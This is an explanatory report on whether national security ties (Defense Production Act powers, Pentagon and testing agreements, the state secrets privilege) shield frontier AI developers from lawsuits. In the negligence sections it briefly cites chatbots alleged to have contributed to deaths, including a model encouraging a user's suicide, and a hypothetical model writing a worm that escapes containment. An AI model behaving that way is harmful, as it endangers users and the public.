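# National security status and the legal accountability of frontier AI developers

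## What national security status means and how AI developers are normally held to account

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. They supply the US military, let government testers examine new models before release, and describe their work as vital to national security. They also face lawsuits from families who blame a chatbot for a death, and are subject to a growing body of state law. Whether their national security ties weaken their legal accountability depends a good deal on which tie is at issue.

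"National security status" is shorthand for the legal and practical ties that make a company matter to defense or intelligence. No single US law confers it, and US law has no category called "strategic national asset". In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that "Frontier AI systems are now strategic assets" and compared the computing capacity the government needs to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The letter asked for chips and data centers, not legal protection. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* traces similar language to the federal AI Action Plan, which presents AI as a national asset. That is a policy label that courts don't have to act on. A commentator in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that AI labs should be treated "like strategic national assets", which implies that the law did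 not yet treat them that way.

### The positions a company can occupy

Legal consequences come from narrower facts about a company, and one company can fit several of these descriptions at once.

A developer that only sells software to an agency is an ordinary supplier, and the sale gives it no protection against suits by anyone else. The sale adds some legal exposure, because a contractor that knowingly submits false claims for payment risks triple damages under the False Claims Act and can lose the right to bid.

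Classified contracts limit what a company may reveal. Its staff need clearances, and disclosing classified information without permission can be a crime. If someone later sues over that work, the company cannot decide on its own to disclose the classified files, even if they would help its case.

An exporter of controlled technology needs the government's permission to send certain items or know-how abroad. Exporter status mostly adds duties. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats a recent US export-control directive as direct evidence of the power Washington can exert over any AI lab. It also describes how, as a side effect, decisions about who may use a model move out of open politics and into the narrower world of national security.

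Participation in government testing is voluntary for now. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for security risks for up to 30 days before launch. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews but had not disclosed its contents. A voluntary review does not by itself excuse a company from state injury law, but it may well produce evidence. A test result could help a developer show that it took care, or help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of a danger, if either can put the result before a jury.

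The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require private companies to accept particular contracts and put them ahead of other work. A clause invoking it is standard in nearly all eligible Pentagon contracts, according to The Conference Board, a business research group, so an ordinary supplier can come under a priority order with little formality. Under the Act's liability provision, section 4557 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, no one is liable for damages or penalties for conduct "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with" an order under the Act.

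The Pentagon came close to testing these powers on an AI developer. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a meeting on February 24 at which officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and use Anthropic's software whether or not the company agreed. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government's power to do this depended on exactly what it was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* includes one argument open to a company, which is that it can resist an order for a product it does not already make. A model stripped of its safety restrictions might be the existing product or a new one, and that question could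 easily have started a court fight.

The Pentagon did not invoke the Act, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). If it had, Anthropic would have lost control over the terms of use, but it could have argued that it was not liable for the results.

The compulsory powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the expiry date but listed the liability shield among the provisions that do not expire with the rest. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension in its August text for a stopgap spending law. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported in September that the stopgap had become law and funds agencies through December 11. A House committee approved a longer-term rewrite, still pending,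 by 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

State ownership is the last position, and no leading US developer is in it. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the prospect in June. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity. A stake of that size would not give a company the government's immunity. In an 1824 case about a bank partly owned by Georgia, the Supreme Court held that a state does not pass its sovereign status to a trading company by becoming a partner in it. The more realistic worry is that owning shares gives the government an incentive not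 to punish a company, since it would lose money by doing so.

### The ordinary checks

Apart from these arrangements, a developer answers to the same bodies as any other business. People it injures can sue for compensation, and customers it misleads can sue under consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices. California and New York have also passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

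All of these forms of accountability depend on information, most of which the companies hold. In a lawsuit, the main way to obtain it is discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Public records laws do not cover private firms, but they let anyone request a government agency's files on its dealings with a company, subject to exemptions for classified material and trade secrets. Congress can demand documents and witnesses. Employees can report wrongdoing, but they may take classified information only to people cleared to receive it. CNAS (2025), a Washington defense think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies and warned that their voluntary sharing with the government will probably be insufficient as transparency becomes more costly.

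### Negligence and product liability for an AI model

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is mostly state law made by judges. Its most general claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. The most detailed recent treatment is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

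An AI developer may be liable for negligence even before it sells or releases a model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical in which researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

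Liability is harder to determine when a criminal misuses a released model. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when the misuse was unforeseeable, and developers' own public warnings about misuse make that defense harder to argue. But "foreseeable" can be interpreted broadly or narrowly. States have disagreed over whether gun makers should be liable for shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they could disagree similarly over AI.

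Industry custom is evidence of how much care is reasonable, but it does not settle the question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat carried no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. The paper argues from this case that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry some legal force, because a jury can use them to judge what a careful developer would have done.

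Product liability depends on whether a product was defective. In some states and for some defects, the maker is liable even if it was careful. It remains unsettled whether an AI model is a "product", and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved the point even for software in general. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive does count software, including AI, as a product. The early American cases may not resolve the question soon, because settlements leave little precedent. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, but in January 2026 the chatbot company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. *Raine v. OpenAI*, which makes similar allegations, began in a California state court in August 2025.

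Even where product liability applies, it generally covers only products that are sold or distributed commercially, so it would not cover the escaped worm, a stolen model or a system that a developer uses only in-house. Negligence law covers those cases, but it protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim.

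Carelessness is also hard to prove. A plaintiff usually needs internal documents to show it and an expert to explain them, and many of the qualified experts used to work at the labs or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff should reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. Although the proposal isn't about national security, it would matter there because a rule that keeps the developer's files secret would do much less harm to a plaintiff who can rely on the chat transcript.

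Changing legal doctrine cannot fix some of the limits of liability. A company cannot pay damages larger than its assets, so the threat of liability is a weak deterrent against the very largest harms, and a developer near insolvency may be tempted to take on riskier work. Liability can also discourage developers from investigating dangers. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, he had concluded that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

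### How a claim can fail, and who ends up paying

Security ties can weaken these checks through several legal rules that are easy to confuse. Understanding each rule requires knowing who may invoke it, what it blocks, and what it leaves in place.

| Rule | Who may invoke it | What it blocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets privilege | The federal government only | Particular evidence, and sometimes the whole case | Any claim the plaintiff can prove from other evidence |
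| Government contractor defense | The company, which must prove that it qualifies | A state-law injury claim over a product built to government specifications | Claims over features the government did not specify |
| Immunity | Whoever the statute protects | Liability, or the suit itself | Claims over conduct outside the statute |
| Indemnity | The company, against whoever promised to pay | Nothing | The victim's whole claim, with someone else paying the bill |
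| Preemption | A defendant whose conduct federal law covers | State-law duties | Federal duties and federal enforcement |

The Vietnam-era defoliant Agent Orange provides examples of three of them. The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). In the 1960s the government used the Defense Production Act to order chemical companies to make the defoliant, and the military dictated the formula and the markings on the drums. Veterans later sued over their illnesses, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before trial. Nearly 300 plaintiffs had opted out of the class action to sue on their own. They lost, and the appeals court based its decision solely on the contractor *defense*.

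One manufacturer, the Wm. T. Thompson Company, had paid about $3.1 million toward the settlement and argued that the Act's liability shield entitled it to reimbursement from the government. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, saying that the provision "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". The company could have raised an immunity as a defense against the veterans' claims, but the provision did not promise to reimburse a company that had already paid them. Indemnity requires a commitment to pay, of the kind Congress authorized for certain nuclear accidents in 1957, and federal officials generally may not promise money that Congress has not appropriated.

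The government also argued that the shield protects a company only against customers whose orders it delays to serve the military. The justices declined to decide that question, so it is still unsettled whether a developer could use the shield against someone its model had injured.

*Privilege* keeps evidence out of a case. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold it. The widows could still pursue their claim, but they had to prove it without the report. *Preemption* sets aside the state law that a claim relies on. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst inside a patient during an artery procedure, and the Court held that federal approval of the device displaced his claims under New York law.

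### Shield or closer supervision

One view is that security ties protect AI developers from being held to account. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, as well as help with Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. The executive branch controls both the contracts and most of the secrets. Even without a conspiracy, an agency that depends on a supplier has reason to be lenient with it, and secrecy rules can keep evidence from people the company has injured.

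The opposing view is that security ties bring closer supervision than a court could. An opinion piece on Fox News' site argues against leaving AI to the states because liability acts only after the harm, while preventing the worst risks takes technical expertise and access to classified systems. This argument has some merit. Testers who know classified details about weapons or cyberattacks can probe a model in ways that no plaintiff's expert could, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe might recover very little because the developer could be insolvent.

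How well supervision holds developers to account depends largely on whether the supervisor can compel them to do anything. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that, unlike the present voluntary review, would make federal evaluation mandatory before release. The evaluator still could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed its deadline. The institute treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop.

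The two views are compatible in many ways. Federal testers might examine a model more closely than any judge could, and a family suing the developer might still never learn what they found. The main disagreement is over whether federal supervision should supplement the courts or replace them.

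## Contracts and testing agreements between AI developers and the US government

Whether government work protects a developer in court depends heavily on what its agreements say about who designed the model, what the customer could do with it, and who would pay if it injured someone. By December 2026 the leading US developers had made five main kinds of arrangement with the federal government, but the full terms of very few were public.

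| Arrangement | Developers | Legal form | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototype awards (2025) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | "Other transaction" agreements | Spending ceilings, initial commitments, heavily redacted contracts |
| Classified network agreements (2026) | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft and four others | Not stated in the announcement | Company names, a one-phrase use standard, excerpts from OpenAI's contract |
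| Government-wide subscriptions (2025) | Anthropic, xAI and others | Commercial purchases | Prices and product descriptions |
| Model testing (2024 and 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Memorandums of understanding with the first two, "agreements" with the rest | Official summaries |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | 24 organizations, including all five developers above | Memorandums of understanding | Signatories and general aims |

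### The 2025 prototype awards

In July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. A ceiling limits what the Pentagon may spend but doesn't commit it to spending anything. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. When the other three awards followed, the publication noted that the companies would receive the full amounts only if the Pentagon exercised all its options.

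The other companies' contracts also began with commitments of about $2 million. The Pentagon notice reprinted in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) gives an initial commitment of $1,999,998, and Anthropic's entry in the HigherGov contract database, *HQ08832590014*, shows the same figure. OpenAI's entry, *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2 million in March 2026, one percent of the ceiling, although the end date had moved to June 2027. The database could miss classified orders and late filings.

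The awards are "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created so that agencies could buy research and prototypes without most of the usual procurement rules. A standard procurement contract contains clauses prescribed by federal regulations, so anyone who knows the type of contract can guess much of its content. The standard terms for commercial products, for example, cancel any license clause that would make the government indemnify the seller without legal authority. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the results and who bears which losses, so the liability terms can be learned only by reading the agreement itself.

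Outsiders have read only parts of some contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They include one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

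The contracts call for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", but leave the design open. According to Anthropic, its staff would work with the Pentagon to identify where AI could help most, then build prototypes by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on the department's data. Because its own engineers would help decide what to build, the developer would find it harder to argue later that it had simply carried out the government's instructions.

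The form of the agreement probably matters less in court than this division of labor. The Supreme Court developed the government contractor defense in a case about an ordinary military purchase, so a plaintiff could argue that it does not extend to other transactions. But the defense depends on the government choosing a design, which it can do under either kind of agreement.

### Classified networks

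Claude, Anthropic's model, was available on classified networks well before 2026 through Palantir, a data software contractor that had built it into its own products. Early in 2026, the Pentagon sought to widen its agreements with AI developers. Anthropic wanted contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and xAI reached deals with the Pentagon in February.

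On May 1 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to run AI on its classified systems. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first seven, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The list extends beyond frontier developers. NVIDIA is chiefly a chip company, Amazon Web Services and Oracle sell cloud computing, and Reflection is a startup that had not publicly released a model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the agreements.

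The announcement permits "lawful operational use" and gives no prices, contract types or liability terms. Warren complained in her letter that the Pentagon had given Congress no contract details beyond that phrase. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused to Anthropic. The terms of the eight agreements may be identical or quite different, so a plaintiff suing one of the companies could not assume that its contract resembled OpenAI's, the only one with published excerpts.

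The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's models. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What OpenAI's published terms cover

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes clauses that allow the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols. They prohibit using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, two days after first publishing the terms, OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance,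 including surveillance with commercially purchased personal data. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

This was a change from the previous year. In June 2025 OpenAI said that government customers must follow its usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. The 2026 clauses instead permit what the law allows, with listed exceptions. The weapons clause depends on human control requirements set elsewhere, and Warren's letter points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

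OpenAI says that the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not widen the permitted uses. The published excerpt supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. It refers to other department directives only as "applicable". OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the models only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it operates, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself.

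OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. The published clauses don't cover liability or indemnity, so they leave open who would pay if the system contributed to a wrongful death, and whether OpenAI would have to cover the government's losses. An injured outsider would have no obvious right to enforce the use restrictions, since contracts generally bind and benefit only the parties. A breach might still help the outsider prove carelessness, if they could find out about it. Under the agreement, OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the military's users, so the people who know most about a failure may not be free to describe it.

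### Standard products and military versions

Some federal sales involve products designed for customers in general. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, arranged several in 2025. An August deal offered all three branches of government access to Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025), and a September deal priced xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency (GSA, 2025). A developer that sells the government its regular product has a weak claim to the contractor defense, because the government accepted a design that already existed. If the same flaw injures a private customer, the federal sale is irrelevant.

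Military versions are harder to classify. Anthropic describes its Claude Gov models as custom built for national security customers, and OpenAI offers custom models for national security "on a limited basis". "Custom" can mean that an agency set detailed requirements and approved the result, or that the company built what it guessed agencies would want. Only an agency's detailed requirements would help the company much in court, and only for the features they covered.

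The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, shows how hard it can be to distinguish a commercial product from one tailored for the military. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's description of ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" and "tailored to warfighter needs". In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would quote the first phrase and OpenAI the second, but neither would settle much without evidence of what had been tailored and on whose orders. That evidence should be easier to obtain than records from the classified networks, because the portal handles sensitive but unclassified material.

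One possible specification is already in public dispute. A version of OpenAI's contract released to The Intercept calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", or one that rarely declines a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both call the document a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed some expanded version of the amendment on February 6.

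The wording could matter a great deal in a lawsuit. Suppose someone was hurt after a military model helped a user do something the public version would have refused to do. If the government had required fewer refusals, OpenAI could argue that the missing refusal was the government's choice. If OpenAI had rejected the clause, it would have to defend the model's behavior as its own. Its public statement that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety system also weakens the argument that the government was responsible, because the more control a developer claims in order to reassure the public, the less it can attribute to the government later. Even a signed clause might not be enough, because "minimal refusal rates" describes a result and leaves the company to work out how to reach it. A court could find that too vague to count as a government design.

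### Models lent for testing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities but does not buy them. In 2024, when CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, NIST announced the center's first agreements, memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements continued under updated memorandums (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

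NIST's summary, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not publish the text of the agreements with the announcement, and the summary does not say who owns the results, when a developer may disclose them, or who would pay if a model caused damage during a test.

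Such a test would give a developer little basis for using the contractor defense, because the evaluators do not specify the product that the public later receives, and the summary describes any improvements that follow as voluntary. Someone suing over an accident during testing would probably have to prove negligence, since lending a model is not a commercial sale.

The test results are more likely to matter as evidence in a lawsuit over the released model. If testers found that a version without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, a plaintiff could argue that the developer knew exactly what its safeguards had to prevent. The developer could answer that the public never had access to that version. If the testing was classified, the plaintiff may be unable to obtain the report, and the developer may find it awkward to use.

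Less information has come out since the summer. In November the Associated Press reported that the testing center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same reporting, calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI, and says that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the separate framework for pre-release reviews under Executive Order 14409 was also still unpublished in September. Without published evaluations to start from, a plaintiff has to know or guess that an unpublished one exists.

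### Energy Department research

The Genesis Mission is a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI, and its stated aims include national security. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. All 24 signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record intentions and commit no money, and some had only expressed interest in response to a public request. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities" for further work.

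EnergyNow (2025) reported that OpenAI would deploy its models in national laboratories, and that Anthropic would supply Claude and a team of engineers to build AI agents for the labs. Anthropic had already announced in 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, would make the company's AI available to more than 10,000 staff.

A memorandum to explore collaboration gives a developer almost no protection against an injury claim, because it neither requires the company to build anything nor entitles it to payment for its losses. Any protection would have to come from the later agreement under which a laboratory used the model. Since contractors run most of the national laboratories, that agreement may be with a private operator, which would make the developer a supplier to a contractor rather than directly to the government.

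### How much revenue comes from government

Published figures give little support to the financial part of a common worry, that developers and the government have come to depend on each other too much to risk a confrontation. OpenAI's defense contract has a $200 million ceiling, or $100 million a year over two years. That is at most about 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. The money on record is only about 0.05 percent of that revenue. It consists of the $2 million commitment and a one-year Cyber Command agreement for $3.5 million, listed in HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. OpenAI's revenue has since grown several times over.

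The same calculation gives different shares of revenue for the other developers. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, which would make its full contract ceiling worth about 0.7 percent, and the Pentagon has since been removing Anthropic's models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the figure for Google is under 0.03 percent. xAI's share is harder to estimate because the company is now part of SpaceX, which sells rocket launches and satellite services to NASA and the Pentagon. SpaceX has much more government revenue to lose than the others, but most of that business is unrelated to AI models.

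These rough estimates leave out sales through intermediaries such as Palantir, classified orders, and the May 2026 agreements, whose prices are unpublished. The true totals could be several times higher. Still, to supply even a tenth of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025, the government would have had to pay $1 billion a year, ten times the annual value of the award's ceiling. The nearly free subscriptions suggest that developers care more about future government business than the current figures show. A company may also want things from the government that don't count as revenue, such as chips and power for data centers.

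Michael said in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, but that it had moved most of its classified work off Anthropic in about six months. He had an interest in making the switch sound easy. But if it was even moderately easy, no single developer is indispensable, and a regulator could probably punish one without weakening the military. The replacements came from Anthropic's direct competitors, however, so the Pentagon would have a much stronger reason to object to a rule or court decision that threatened all of the leading developers at once.

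## The state secrets privilege in lawsuits against companies

The state secrets privilege is the most powerful tool officials have for keeping a developer's military work out of court. It covers evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and it applies even in suits between private parties. Judges have sometimes dismissed the whole suit because of the privilege, and the company has escaped liability without showing that it did nothing wrong. But much of what an injured person would want to know about an AI model is not a military secret.

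### The accident report in *Reynolds*

The modern rules come from *Reynolds*, the 1953 Supreme Court case over the Air Force bomber crash. The plane was testing secret electronic equipment when it crashed in 1948, killing three civilian observers. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, who then treated the Air Force's negligence as established. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. It found a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention the secret equipment, and noted that the widows could question the surviving crew instead. The widows settled for $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded them, according to Inside the Air Force (2003).

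The report became public in 2000. It contained evidence of negligence but no secrets, according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* is about Judy Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash. The victims' families tried to reopen the case, alleging that the Air Force had deceived the Supreme Court.

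They failed. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) recounts that one judge thought the report might have revealed developments in Air Force engineering, and that an appeals court found the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as truthful. So it has not been established that the Air Force lied. Still, no judge had read the report when the Supreme Court upheld the claim of secrecy.

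### From the claim to the judge's decision

The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, usually through a public declaration and a classified one that only the judge may read. The U.S. government's *Memorandum in Support of the United States’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2017), filed in the contract dispute *Wever v. AECOM*, lists further checks that the Justice Department adopted as policy in 2009. A senior official makes a written recommendation, a committee reviews it, and the attorney general must approve before the Justice Department will defend the claim. The policy also bars using the privilege to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

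A private company can neither claim the privilege nor waive it. If the government is not already a party to the suit, it has to intervene to claim the privilege, and it may do so at any stage. A developer that hoped to benefit from it would have to persuade officials that real secrets were at risk.

The judge then decides whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. The Ninth Circuit said in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) that classification alone does not meet this standard. The decision is important for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where several leading developers are based. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim of privilege, if necessary by reading the documents in private.

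In practice, judges defer heavily to the executive branch. One reason is the "mosaic" theory, which holds that an adversary could combine several harmless-looking facts to deduce a secret. Judges doubt they can identify those facts themselves. Once a judge upholds the privilege claim, the evidence is excluded no matter how much the plaintiff needs it.

Sometimes the case continues without the privileged evidence, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Reynolds*. If the plaintiff can no longer prove the basic elements of the claim, the judge dismisses it. The judge may also dismiss the case if the defendant needs the privileged evidence for a valid defense. Elsea and Liu give the example of *White v. Raytheon* (2008), in which the widow of a Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile blamed a malfunction. The judge thought she might be able to make her case from unclassified evidence, but dismissed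 it because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

Several appeals courts also dismiss cases in which secret and public facts are so closely connected that any trial would risk revealing the secrets. Such a dismissal can end a lawsuit even when the plaintiff has enough public evidence to win.

In a criminal case, the government must drop the prosecution if it withholds a secret that the accused reasonably needs for a defense. In a civil suit, the injured person usually bears the loss, even though the secret belongs to the government.

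A separate rule, the *Totten* bar, ends a suit without any of these steps. It comes from an 1876 case in which the estate of a Civil War spy sued for his pay, and the Supreme Court held that no court could hear a claim based on a secret espionage contract. The Court has since applied the rule to a suit by two people who said they had spied for the CIA, and to one that depended on whether the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. Because the rule is harsh, the Ninth Circuit told trial judges to examine the evidence under *Reynolds* first in most cases. The *Totten* bar would be hard to apply to an AI contract that the Pentagon has announced, but it might cover a developer's undisclosed work for an intelligence agency.

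### Two suits over the USS Stark

In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 of its crew. Families sued General Dynamics and other companies that had made the ship's defenses, including the Phalanx system, which was supposed to shoot down incoming missiles. They brought ordinary product liability claims, alleging that the companies had designed, built and tested the equipment badly.

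In the Second Circuit's *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the plaintiff, who represented one sailor's estate, had to establish what the ship's weapons were supposed to do, whether the crew had tried to use them, and whether they had failed because the manufacturers were careless. The Navy secretary declared that all the necessary information was classified, including the rules on when the crew could fire, the accuracy of the radar, and test results showing deficiencies in one system that the Navy had not yet corrected. The judges dismissed the suit before discovery, reasoning that anything the plaintiff could still find would be no more reliable than "dockside rumor".

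A second group of families was better prepared when it sued in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (Fifth Circuit, 1992). The families offered 2,500 pages of material that they said was already public, including eleven congressional reports and statements from the ship's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees. The judges conceded that a jury might find "problems, or even wrongdoing" by the company in this evidence.

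The judges dismissed the suit anyway, because the documents described only the general limits of the Phalanx and the families needed to show what it should have done against these particular missiles. They added that even a complete case built on public evidence could not go to trial, because witnesses who knew secrets might reveal them under cross-examination.

The manufacturers may not have been to blame. Navy investigators attributed the missiles' success mainly to failures by the captain and crew, and Iraq paid more than $27 million in compensation for the deaths. But the families also alleged that the contractors had fraudulently concealed defects, and no jury considered this claim.

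### When the company cannot answer the accusation

The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning in *Jeppesen*. Five men alleged that the CIA had flown them to secret detention and torture abroad, and that Jeppesen Dataplan, a flight planning company, had arranged the flights. The government intervened before the company filed an answer. The court accepted that the CIA program's existence was no longer secret, because the president had acknowledged it, and that the privilege did not cover the hundreds of pages of public documents the men had submitted.

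The judges nevertheless dismissed the case, by six votes to five according to the International Crimes Database. The majority assumed that the men could prove everything from public documents, so better evidence would not have helped them. It held that Jeppesen could not respond to any of their claims without exposing how the CIA does or does not operate. The majority applied this reasoning even to the claim that Jeppesen should have known what its services were for, which resembles ordinary negligence.

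In *Wever v. AECOM*, two former government employees and their companies alleged that a contractor had misused their confidential information to win a classified contract. They sued in a Virginia state court in 2012, seeking $69 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Government Assertion of State Secrets Privilege in Private Party Litigation* (2017). The government intervened five years later, moved the case to federal court, and claimed privilege over the contracting agency's identity and details of the contract's performance. *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration* (2020), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the judge dismissed the suit on all three grounds: the plaintiffs could not prove their case, the contractor could not defend itself, and a trial would risk disclosure.

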